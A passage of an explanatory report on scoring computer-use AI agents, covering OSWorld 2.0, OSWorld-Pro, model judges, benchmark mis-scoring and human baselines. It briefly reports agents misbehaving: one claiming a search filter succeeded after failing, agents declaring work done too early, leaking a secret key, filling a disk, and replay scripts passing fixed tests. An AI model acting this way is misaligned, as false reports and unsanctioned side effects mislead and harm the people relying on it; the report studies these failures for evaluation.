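| Opens medical letters while looking for the receipt | Perhaps nothing | The trajectory |
| Puts the receipt on a public link, then removes it | Perhaps nothing | The trajectory |

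The tester can detect the deleted claim and the company-wide email by comparing more of the final state with the starting state. This comparison may miss the letters and the public link, because the harm can be over before the check runs.

### OSWorld 2.0: many checks on one final state

Pass-or-fail scoring is too crude for a long task because an agent that never opens the mailbox and one that does everything except press "Submit" both score zero. XLANG Lab therefore divided the score for each OSWorld 2.0 task into checkpoints, with an average of 27.25 per task. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, the evaluator tests all of them on the final state, so the agent can do the work in any order.

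The benchmark has 108 workflows, ranging from visa applications to video editing. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for a task in the original OSWorld. Almost two-thirds of the workflows require at least two applications or services. XLANG Lab built 31 websites for the benchmark, including a bank, an email service and an expense system, so it could set the starting records and inspect the final ones.

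Some of the tasks also test whether an agent asks questions and notices changes. A language model plays the user and answers from a limited set of facts about the task. In ten tasks, an email or chat message arrives while the agent is working and changes what it has to do. An agent that guesses a missing amount or ignores a new spending limit will usually leave the wrong figure in the final state, so the evaluator doesn't need to score whether the agent asked or read the message.

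XLANG Lab also uses eight checks for harmful side effects on a subset of tasks, and reports the results separately from the main score. The checks cover leaked credentials, damaged documents, excessive disk use, unexpected background processes and four kinds of weakened security. In one task, an agent uploaded a software project but published a secret access key with it. In another, an agent downloaded 372 MB of audio when about 398 MB of disk space was left, and filled the disk. Checking only the requested result could have missed both problems.

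### The June 2026 results

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains the two main scores. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints satisfied. The checkpoints have different weights, so some count for more than others. These were the leading results in June 2026, with up to 500 steps per task:

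| Model and setting | Binary completion | Partial score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $33.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $35.80 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $25.50 |

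Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the gap between the two scores is now more informative than their level. A partial score of 54.8% could mean that the agent did about half of every job. In fact, Opus 4.8 completed about a fifth of the tasks, so its average on the rest was:

(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 43%

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had nearly the same partial score, but Opus 4.7 with batching completed about six more of the 108 tasks. An employer who compared only their partial scores would have missed that difference.

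Batching cut the number of steps by almost half for both Opus models, but its effect on completion is less certain. The gains of 2.1 and 4.3 points amount to about two and five tasks, which could be partly luck. They may also come partly from the step limit, since a batched agent can do more before reaching it. When Opus 4.7 took one action per step, running out of steps or time was a substantial problem in 26 tasks.

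Completion fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, 17% of those that take between 90 and 137 minutes, and none of the 17 that take 163 minutes or more. Opus 4.7 followed almost the same pattern. Some decline is inevitable when one failed checkpoint fails the whole task, because there are more chances to go wrong in a longer task.

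*OSWORLD 2.0* traces many of the failures to poor tracking and verification. In a purchasing task, new chat messages changed the budget and the approved supplier while the agent was working. Agents often treated the messages as irrelevant and kept to the old rules. They also spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. In most attempts by the four models that XLANG Lab studied closely, the agent stopped or declared the job done too early.

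The benchmark's expense claim shows how an agent can finish a job without getting it right. The employee had attended a conference and given a talk, and needed to claim for registration, flights and accommodation. One attempt took 493 steps across five applications. The agent found the account codes in the policy, compared receipts with bank charges, took the employee number from an old claim and submitted a report with five expense lines. The attempt scored 0.76 because the agent entered the wrong location for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. An accounts department might well send the claim back despite this fairly high score.

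### OSWorld-Pro: subgoals along the way

Checkpoints on the final state can't show where an agent got stuck or how long it took to recover. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the steps along the way. The NVIDIA benchmark has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, or about nine per task. Many tasks involve at least four applications, less common programs or unfamiliar versions of Linux.

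A language model split each task into subgoals, and people corrected the result. Annotators then went through recorded attempts step by step and answered four questions:

1. Which subgoal is the agent working on?
2. Can the agent complete that subgoal in this environment?
3. Does this step make progress?
4. Does this step complete the subgoal?

The work took 5 to 20 hours per task and produced 67,264 labels. For each attempt, a reviewer answered the same questions before seeing the annotator's answers.

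The subgoals have a fixed order, unlike OSWorld 2.0's checkpoints. Wang and colleagues dropped tasks in which later subgoals didn't depend on earlier ones. The taxi claim would need a small change to fit this format, because the employee can find the receipt and the account code in either order. A tester could combine them into one subgoal, such as "has both the receipt and the code".

The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent completes every subgoal that people judged feasible. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their scoring, so this gap doesn't show how much stricter subgoals are than final-state checks. Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 77.7%, but each model ran only once. With 305 tasks, the margin of error is about five points, so the leading models were effectively tied.

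### How far to trust a model judge

Human labelling takes 5 to 20 hours per attempt, which is impractical to repeat for every new one, so Wang and colleagues used a language model as the judge. It receives all the screenshots, actions and written reasoning from an attempt in one request and answers the same four questions for every step. Judging all 305 tasks with the best model cost about $250, or 82 cents per task.

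To test the judge, the researchers compared both its answers and the reviewers' independent answers with the annotators' labels. The scores below are macro-F1 out of 100, which averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no" so that the rarer answer counts equally.

| Question about each step | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it for? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
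| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was almost as good as a person at recognising completed subgoals but much worse at recognising impossible ones. Annotators considered the subgoal impossible in about 15% of steps, and the judge in about 5%. Impossible subgoals are hard to recognise because a menu option that the agent can't see may not exist or may be in a submenu it hasn't opened. This weakness has less effect on the main score, which uses people's decisions about feasibility.

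The main score is less reliable than the judge's accuracy on single subgoals suggests, because even small errors about completion add up over a task. The judge got the final status of 94.1% of subgoals right, compared with 95.6% for the reviewers. With 9.2 subgoals per task and independent errors, the judge would make at least one mistake in 1 − 0.941⁹·² ≈ 43% of tasks, and a human reviewer in about 34%. Real errors probably cluster in difficult tasks, and some wouldn't change whether the task passed, so the true effect should be smaller.

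Two other possible biases are harder to measure. The judge might favour models from its own family, although GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself below four Claude models. The judge also reads the agent's reasoning, so a confident statement that a step worked could influence its decision.

XLANG Lab gives model judges a much smaller role. They decide 11.53% of the total score in OSWorld 2.0 and never more than half of any task's score. They answer yes-or-no questions that a program can't easily answer, such as whether an email suits its purpose. In a test on 20 tasks, four candidate judges agreed with people on 93.0% to 98.5% of checkpoints and did better on text than on images. XLANG Lab accepts a judge's instructions only if they lead it to reject wrong results that closely resemble right ones. For the taxi claim, a suitable test would include a receipt for $48.20 from a different ride.

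### What subgoals reveal, and what they hide

Tracking subgoals can reveal a lot of wasted work in a successful attempt. In one task, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. A check of the final state alone would have given it full marks. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol took 4.9 steps for each subgoal it completed, while Claude Sonnet 5 took 9.9. On impossible subgoals, Opus 5 averaged 9.5 steps and Sonnet 5 averaged 39.8. If the expense system is down, an agent that keeps trying for 40 steps will cost more and take longer to tell the employee about the problem.

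Subgoals can also show a developer what to fix. In Wang and colleagues' results, 78% of MiniMax M3's keyboard actions made progress, but only 39% of its clicks did. The clicks that failed were often in the wrong place. A developer couldn't have told poor clicking from poor planning by a low success rate alone.

These figures depend on the judge's assessment of progress, which is one of its two weak points, so small differences between models mean little. The annotation rules also put careful agents at a disadvantage, because a check usually doesn't count as progress unless it reveals a problem or changes what the agent does next. In the taxi claim, an agent that compares a correct form with the receipt before submitting would get no credit for the comparison. Yet that comparison is row 4.1 of the step table, and skipping such checks is one of the main failures in OSWorld 2.0.

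A completed subgoal can also be undone later. OSWorld-Pro counts a subgoal as completed if any step completed it. Suppose the agent enters the account code correctly, attaches the receipt, and doesn't notice that the form has reloaded and cleared the code. The agent could still get credit for "Enter the account code" even though the submitted claim has no code. A final-state check would catch the empty field.

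### Two claims with the same score

Weighted checkpoints have a problem of their own, which a small invented example shows. For n checkpoints with weights wᵢ, let cᵢ be 1 if checkpoint i passes and 0 if it fails:

partial score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Two agents file the taxi claim:

| Checkpoint | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date matches the receipt | 10 | 1 | 1 |
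| Amount is 48.20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Account code is right | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Receipt is attached | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Optional note gives the purpose of the trip | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Claim is submitted | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| **Partial score** | | **85%** | **85%** |

Agent A's claim goes to the approver without an optional note. Agent B's claim remains a draft, so the employee doesn't get the money. Binary completion doesn't separate the agents either, because each missed a checkpoint and scores zero.

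Giving submission a bigger weight only partly solves the problem. If its weight rose from 15 to 40, Agent B's score would fall to 85/125 = 68%. An agent that prepared perfect drafts but never submitted one would also average 68%, which might look acceptable beside an agent that makes various small mistakes.

It is better to mark the checkpoints that a claim can't do without and require all of them:

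usable = c(date) × c(amount) × c(code) × c(receipt) × c(submitted)

Agent A gets 1 and Agent B gets 0. The share of usable claims can then be the main result, with the partial score beside it to show how close the rest came to being usable. To decide which checkpoints are essential, the tester can ask the accounts department which mistakes would make it return a claim.

### Choosing what to score

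Most tests should score the outcome. The tester writes down what must be true at the end and what must not have changed, then compares the system before and after each attempt. For the taxi claim, that means one correct new claim, the old claims untouched, and no messages except permitted questions. If too many attempts fail, the tester can add subgoals to find out where they fail, but the subgoal results shouldn't replace the main result.

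A step should get its own score only if it is binding, meaning that the employer would object if the agent skipped it. Reading the current policy is binding, but a record that the agent loaded the policy page doesn't prove that it used the page. The tester can check this more convincingly by changing the taxi code on the test version of the page. An agent that copies last month's code will then submit the wrong one and fail the ordinary outcome check, so the tester doesn't need to score the reading separately.

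The employee's approval before "Submit" needs a separate check, because the expense system may store the same record with or without it. The harness can log the request, the employee's answer and the submission, along with the details the employee saw. A short program can then confirm that the approval came before the submission and that the agent changed nothing after the employee approved.

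## Checking that the score measures what it claims to

An agent can file the taxi claim correctly and score zero because the receipt's file name doesn't match the one set in the checker. It can also get full marks for a claim that the accounts department would send back. Before relying on a score, a tester should check that the task is possible, that the recording shows what happened, that the checker scores results correctly, and that success depends on the skill the test is supposed to measure.

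### A second look at 150 failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 public trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models from different companies labelled every trajectory, using the screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the trajectories, including all 74 on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' answers.

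| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Real failure | Checker error | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks that depend on images) | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (questions to answer on the live web) | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **150** | **122** | **16** | **7** | **5** |

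The benchmarks had wrongly failed 23 of the 150 attempts, or 15.3%. In 10.7% of the attempts the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result, and in 4.7% the task was broken. With a sample this size, the true rate could be between 10.4% and 22.0%. The rate also depended on who was judging. It ranged from 7.7% for one of the models to 20.2% for one of the human groups on the 104 attempts that everyone labelled.

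Dong and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake that caused each of the 122 real failures. In 39.3% of them, the agent didn't check its work properly or didn't respond to what it saw. Most of these agents kept repeating an action that had no effect, including one that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times on a page that never changed. Planning errors, such as ignoring part of the instruction, caused 35.2%. Errors in carrying out a reasonable plan caused 13.9%, and the rest were unclear or didn't fit these groups.

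Only 9 of the 122 agents failed because they chose the wrong control or clicked in the wrong place. A developer who saw only the low scores might have spent months improving how agents click. But the two AI labellers agreed only moderately on the causes of failure. The web attempts also came from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so current agents may fail for different reasons.

### Is the task still possible?

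Some of the broken AssistantBench tasks sent agents to search engines that returned errors or CAPTCHAs. One OSWorld task required agents to give the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

Tasks on live websites go out of date quickly. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, then about two years old, and found that 47% were impossible or had an outdated reference route. Self-hosting the websites helps, but doesn't remove the problem. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on only 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified, because the other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that the researchers couldn't download.

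Epoch AI audited OSWorld's tasks after a major update in July 2025. One reviewer examined every task and another checked a random sample. They estimated that about 10% of the tasks relied on live web data. In one of these, the agent has to find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor. The checker relies on elements being at exact places in the page's code, so every agent would fail if TripAdvisor changed the page's structure. The reviewers also estimated that about 10% of tasks had serious errors, such as a reference answer with the wrong average price.

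Broken tasks matter more as agents improve. If 5% of tasks are impossible, they account for a quarter of the failures of an agent that scores 80%, and half the failures of one that scores 90%.

The taxi claim could also go out of date. If the policy allows claims only within 90 days, a task that uses a receipt dated March will be impossible by July.

### Does the recording show the decisive moment?

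When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the recordings, the two AI labellers changed 12 and 13 of their verdicts. One labeller found 8 checker errors instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

Even when every screenshot is saved, some AI judges are given only the last one, and others are given so many that they miss important details. Xue and colleagues built a judge called WebJudge that lists the task's requirements and then selects the screenshots relevant to them. Its verdicts matched people's on 85.7% of attempts. With the same underlying model, the match was 79.5% for a judge given only the last screenshot and 78.7% for one given all of them.

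Some evidence of whether an agent succeeded never appears on the screen. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI judge tools to inspect the computer after each attempt by running commands and opening programs. This judge matched human verdicts on 92.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at OSWorld tasks. The best judge that had only the recording, with screenshots from the last 15 steps, matched them on 84.7%.

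If the claim form briefly shows "attachment too large" but still gives a claim number, the last screenshot looks like a success. The tester needs the saved claim to see that the receipt is missing, and a screenshot from just after the upload to see why.

An agent's own account is the weakest evidence of what it did. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The AI judge accepted this claim. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives human reviewers a sensible order of evidence: saved records, screenshots from before and after each action, the results of the actions, the final answer, and last the agent's own notes.

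### Does the checker accept every correct result?

Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 attempts by agents built on four models. The benchmarks' official checkers accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. In one WebArena task, an agent named the right national park in a full sentence, but the checker accepted only the name on its own.

These false failures can change which agent looks better. WebArena's checker scored Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o (29.5% to 25.6%), but the experts scored GPT-4o higher (42.3% to 33.3%).

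The scores of more recent agents have the same problem. Gan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, in four settings. Reviewing the failures raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, and the largest increase was from 43 successes to 57. Between 8% and 11% of the recorded failures were really successes, which is close to Dong and colleagues' 10.7%.

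Two reviewers working with Cui and colleagues agreed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 34 of the OSWorld tasks it was marked as failing. Those were roughly one in five of its recorded failures, and counting them as successes raises its score on the 361 tasks from 55.9% to about 65%. In one case, the agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with typed commands instead of the settings menu. In another, it named a photo "Mount Huashan.jpg", which the checker rejected, although it accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".

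The taxi claim's checker should accept both 48.2 and 48.20, and the receipt under any file name. The instruction should identify any step the agent must follow.

### Does it reject every wrong one?

Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit can't show how many passes were wrong. The studies that did look at passes disagree.

In Lù and colleagues' data, experts rejected about 16% of the attempts that official checkers had passed. The rate ranged from zero on WorkArena to 75% on AssistantBench. But when Cui and colleagues read every attempt that the repaired version of OSWorld had passed, they found no false passes.

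A checker that is too lenient produces a false pass only when an agent makes a mistake the checker doesn't catch. Epoch AI found an OSWorld task in which the agent must zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet displayed at 260%. The checker accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

Testers can find such weaknesses by giving the checker results they know are wrong. *Screen2Bench* (2026) does this for tasks that AI models built. Of 46 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 built with a baseline method, 40 didn't work properly. In 32 of those, the checker accepted a wrong attempt, such as an unfinished job or an incorrect value in a field. Of 40 tasks built with Screen2Bench's own method, 3 didn't work.

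AI judges can be more lenient still. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, compared three judges with human labels on 140 attempts:

| Judge | Human-labelled failures it passed | Human-labelled successes it failed |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 22% | 33% |
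| Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

WebVoyager is a set of tasks on live websites. Switching its judge to a newer model greatly reduced false passes, but the judge then failed many more good attempts.

A judge validated on last year's agents may be too lenient with this year's better ones, so its measured error rates may no longer apply. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reanalysed Lù and colleagues' data and found that judges wrongly accepted more failures from stronger agents, whose failures are more convincing.

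Human reviewers miss errors too. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 attempts that Lù and colleagues' experts had called successes, and rejected eight. In a separate exercise, reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. Some of these changes may reflect different standards for what counts as finished.

### Did the agent use the ability being tested?

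An agent can earn part of its OSWorld score with little or no use of the screen, although many readers take a high score to mean that it is good at using one. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. In a further 30%, an agent can replace much of the screen work with terminal commands and Python scripts. For example, one task asks the agent to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can also pass by using a short script.

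Suppose an agent scores 80%. If it passes every task in the 45% that need little or no screen work, its success rate on the rest is:

(80 − 45) / 55 ≈ 64%

Another agent might score 80% on both groups and get the same total. An agent that improves from 70% to 80% may have become better at writing scripts but no better at using menus. The overall score still supports the claim that an agent can do simple jobs on a Linux computer. To support a claim about skill at using the screen, a tester should report the two groups separately or remove the terminal and other ways to run code.

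OSWorld also partly measures how well an agent guesses what the instruction means. One instruction is to "align the first textbox" on a slide, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the wording was clear enough. An agent that moves the box instead of the text inside it may still be good at using the program.

On the web, a search engine can provide the shortcut. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer, without doing anything else on the site. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web, the team's own set of 300 tasks. Developers had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, but OpenAI's Operator completed only 61% of Online-Mind2Web when people judged the results.

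An agent may not need to look at the screen at all. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes a small script that replays a recorded series of actions without ever seeing the screen. It beat leading models on well-known benchmarks whose tasks never change. If a task starts in exactly the same state and responds the same way every time, a series of actions that worked once will always work. The script's expected score therefore equals the chance that the agent it copies succeeds at least once in k attempts:

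1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here p is the agent's chance of success on one attempt, assuming the attempts are independent. If the agent succeeds half the time, a script that can copy from three of its attempts would have an 87.5% chance of succeeding. In the taxi claim, changing the fare, the date and the order of the emails before each run would make such a script fail.

### What the OSWorld team repaired

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the largest of these repairs. The team had spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before its release in 2024, but users and AI companies reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months. About ten people then spent roughly two months fixing them.

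| Problem | Typical repair |
|---|---|
| A website changed its layout | Check the web address instead of the page's code |
| A website blocked the agent | Connect through a proxy, or use a similar site |
| A booking date had passed | Allow bookings eight or more months ahead instead of four |
| An instruction had several meanings | State the file format, location or scope |
| The checker knew only one solution | Add other correct solutions and tolerate small differences in colour or format |
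| A program was still loading when the task began | Wait until the file is open |

Some tasks the team had labelled impossible turned out to be possible. For example, an agent could change the background in the code editor VS Code by installing an extension.

XLANG Lab mostly changed the checkers rather than the tasks, to keep scores as comparable as possible. Even so, a rise in scores between the old and new versions may come partly from the repairs. Epoch AI found that the team had changed about 10% of the instructions since the July 2025 release, so a score is hard to interpret without the version and date.

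The repairs also left many errors. Dong and colleagues' OSWorld sample and Cui and colleagues' attempts both came from the repaired version, and close to a fifth of the failing scores in each were wrong. OSWorld 2.0 avoids one source of errors by using XLANG Lab's own websites, which can't change unexpectedly.

### Correcting a score

A tester who knows both error rates can estimate the true score:

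corrected score = s + f(1 − s) − gs

Here s is the reported score, f is the share of failures that are wrong, and g is the share of passes that are wrong. For an agent with a score of 80%, Dong and colleagues' rate of 15.3% and no false passes:

0.80 + (0.153 × 0.20) − 0 ≈ 83%

This counts broken tasks as successes, although nobody completed them. Removing them from the total instead gives almost the same result, 82.9%. Uncertainty in the 15.3% figure puts the result between about 82% and 84%.

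The assumption about false passes matters more, because an agent that scores 80% has four times as many passes as failures. If 3.8% of the passes are wrong, they cancel the whole correction. If 16% are wrong, as Lù and colleagues found, the corrected score would be about 70%. The 16% rate comes from older agents on other benchmarks, so it may not apply here, and the 15.3% rate may not apply either.

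Scores also vary by chance. On 361 tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is larger than the correction. Testers should therefore publish the original score beside the corrected one, as Gan and colleagues did.

### A checklist for the tester

1. Shortly before the test, ask someone who hasn't seen the solution to complete each task with the information and tools the agent will have. Repair or remove any task they can't finish.
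2. Reset the system and run the checker before anyone does the task. It should report a failure.
3. Give the checker several correct claims that people filed by different routes, then several wrong ones: a claim for $43.20, a claim without a receipt, an unsubmitted draft and a duplicate.
4. Save a screenshot before and after every action, the output of every tool, and the final records.
5. Run a script that replays an old attempt, and an agent that has only a terminal. If either scores well, the test doesn't show that an agent can use a screen.
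6. Run each task several times with different fares and dates. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, point out that an agent can succeed at a task once and fail when it repeats the same task. If it has an 80% chance each time, it will succeed in all five of five runs only 33% of the time.
7. Read a random sample of passes as well as failures, and look for reasons to reject the passes. A tester would need to read about 80 passes without finding an error to be 95% confident that fewer than 3.8% are wrong.
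8. Record the version of the tasks, the checker and the harness with every score, and run older agents again after any repair.

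## Comparing the agent with a person on success, steps and time

An agent that files 90% of taxi claims correctly may be better or worse than the employees it works for, who also pick wrong account codes and forget to press "Submit". The employer can't tell without a human baseline for success, steps or time.

### Giving both sides the same job

A tester should match these conditions for the agent and the people, or at least report where they differ:

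| Condition | How the comparison could go wrong in the taxi claim |
|---|---|
| Task | The agent searches a mailbox with ten emails, and the employee searches their own |
| Screen | The employee sees a two-second error message that falls between the agent's screenshots |
| Tools | The agent has a terminal, and the employee has only a browser |
| Information | The agent gets the full step table, and the employee gets one sentence |
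| Limits | The harness stops the agent at 80 steps, and the employee carries on until the claim is in |
| Attempts | The tester keeps the best of ten agent runs and the employee's only attempt |
| Skill | The employee started last week, or has filed a claim every month for years |

The step limit and the number of attempts can greatly change an agent's score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results on the repaired version of OSWorld, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The 100-step score is the fairest of these to compare with a human score, because it comes closest to having no limit. Another agent, built on GPT-5, averaged 62.6% with one attempt per task and reached 69.9% when it could choose from ten attempts.

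The skill of the people tested matters just as much. On WebArena, Zhou and colleagues measured human success at 78.24%. Xie and colleagues gave 100 of the same tasks to their own participants, who succeeded on 88%. Sampling explains part of this gap, but an agent that scored 83% would beat the first group and lose to the second. For the taxi claim, a sensible test would include some employees who have never used the expense system and some who use it every month, and would report the two groups separately.

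Small samples also make the comparison imprecise. With 50 claims on each side and success rates around 90%, the difference between the agent and the people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The employer would need several hundred claims to detect a difference of five points.

### Limits for the machine and limits for the person

Giving the agent and the person the same conditions sometimes means restricting the agent. In matches DeepMind announced in January 2019, its AlphaStar agent beat two professional players 10–0 at StarCraft II, a real-time war game. People see most of the game through a camera window they move around the map, but AlphaStar could see all the visible parts of the map at once. One of the professionals then beat a version that had to move a camera, but that version had trained for only about a week, so the camera may not have been the only reason it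 lost.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a later version of AlphaStar that had a camera view and was limited to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It still ranked above 99.8% of the game's officially ranked players. Because of the limit, it couldn't win just by issuing orders faster than any person could. But its play wasn't fully comparable to a person's, since it could select its units anywhere on the map more freely than a person can.

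In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) distinguishes performance, which is how well a person or machine does on a particular test, from competence, which is the underlying ability. Either can do badly because of a limit unrelated to the ability being tested. Firestone therefore recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each.

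One of his examples concerns images that look meaningless to people but that a computer confidently labels as, say, an armadillo. The computer has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from the computer's labels, they tended to pick the same ones, even though the mistake seems like one no person would make.

A tester could do something similar with the taxi claim by showing employees a still picture after each action, with no sound or motion. If they also miss the brief "attachment too large" message, the agent's missing it is only weak evidence of poor judgment, and the designer should fix what the agent is shown. The opposite test is to remove the agent's terminal and stop it from entering several fields at once.

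Whether to give the agent and the person the same limits depends on the question. A researcher testing whether an agent understands a form as well as a person does should match their limits closely. An employer who wants to know which of the two prepares better claims should let each work normally, because the agent's typing speed and the employee's peripheral vision will also affect their work on the job.

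### Who scored 72.36% on OSWorld

Companies that describe their agents as better than people at using a computer are often comparing them with OSWorld's human baseline of 72.36%, or 267 of 369 tasks. Xie and colleagues got this figure from computer science students who had basic software skills but hadn't seen the tasks or used the software before. The median task took the students 112 seconds, and many tasks took 15 minutes or more.

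The students' success rate ranged only from 70.5% to 75.0% across five groups of tasks, including office software, professional programs and jobs that needed several applications. GPT-4's rate, in the best setting of the time, ranged from 3% to 27%, so an employer should look at the score for the relevant kind of task.

People with more preparation do much better. For *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), two graduate students worked out a route through every task, using the forum posts and guides that many of the tasks came from. They then carried out each route by hand until OSWorld's checker passed it, so they eventually completed all 369 tasks. The human success rate on OSWorld therefore ranges from 72% to 100%, depending on how much the people know and how long they may spend.

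The students also took an older version of the test. XLANG Lab has since repaired many of the tasks and checkers, but its OSWorld website still lists the 2024 human figure beside the repaired version and doesn't mention a new measurement. Faulty checkers presumably caused some of the students' failures. An agent that is "above human" on OSWorld has therefore completed a larger share of the repaired tasks than computer science students who were new to the software completed of the original ones. This doesn't establish whether the agent is better than someone who uses a spreadsheet every day.

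### Current scores

According to Yutori, the first agent to pass this baseline scored 72.6% in December 2025, with ten attempts at each task. In February 2026, an agent passed it with one attempt at each task, and by April two models had done so without a separate tool for running code. By 7 August, the best system had reached 90.2% with such a tool. Without one, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%.

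Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have changed even faster since June, when the best model completed 20.6% of the tasks. The newest results are on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives scores on version 2.1. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses an August release of version 2.0. Both companies report only the partial score, on the tasks that work without internet access. The public leaderboard for *OSWORLD 2.0* also gives binary completion but doesn't yet include the newest models.

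| Reported by | Version | Model | Partial score | Binary completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.1, offline tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | Not given |
| Anthropic | 2.1, offline tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | Not given |
| Anthropic | 2.1, offline tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% | Not given |
| Anthropic | 2.1, offline tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | Not given |
| OpenAI | 2.0, offline tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given |
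| OpenAI | 2.0, offline tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | Not given |
| Leaderboard | 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 77.7% | 44.3% |
| Leaderboard | 2.0 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 69.6% | 39.3% |
| Leaderboard | 2.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% |

Ranking all nine rows together would be a mistake. GPT-6 Astra appears twice, seven points apart, because the version or the set-up changed. The leaderboard also lists Opus 5 twice at the same effort setting, once with 44.3% binary completion and once with 31.4%, with no explanation for the difference. Steel.dev, which collects these results, warns that the June and August releases differ in both tasks and grading, and that Anthropic modified both for its test of Fable 5.1, which completed 41.7% of the tasks.

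Judging by its partial score, Fable 5.2 probably completes well over 44% of the tasks, but we can't tell how many from that score. We also can't tell whether it succeeds more often than people, because the main results in *OSWORLD 2.0* include the time that the tasks take a skilled person but no human success rate.

### Is computer use solved?

In *Computer Using AI is Solved*, Furze (2026) argues that AI computer use is mostly solved, citing the releases of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Furze, an education consultant, relies on simple examples from everyday work and regularly uses a browser agent to manage a website, update course materials and do business admin. Artificial Analysis reached a similar conclusion from its browser-based office tasks.

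Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) made the opposite case in July. It relied on three tests:

- OSWorld 2.0, where the best model completed 20.6% of tasks
- Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, where the best result was 26.2%
- WebGames, a set of simple web tasks that need quick reactions and good control of the mouse, where people succeed more than 95% of the time

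The first two figures are out of date. Completion on OSWorld 2.0 has more than doubled, and OpenAI reports 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam. Snorkel AI, which hosts the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, lists GPT-6.2 Astra first on a newer version of Agents' Last Exam, with 47.5%.

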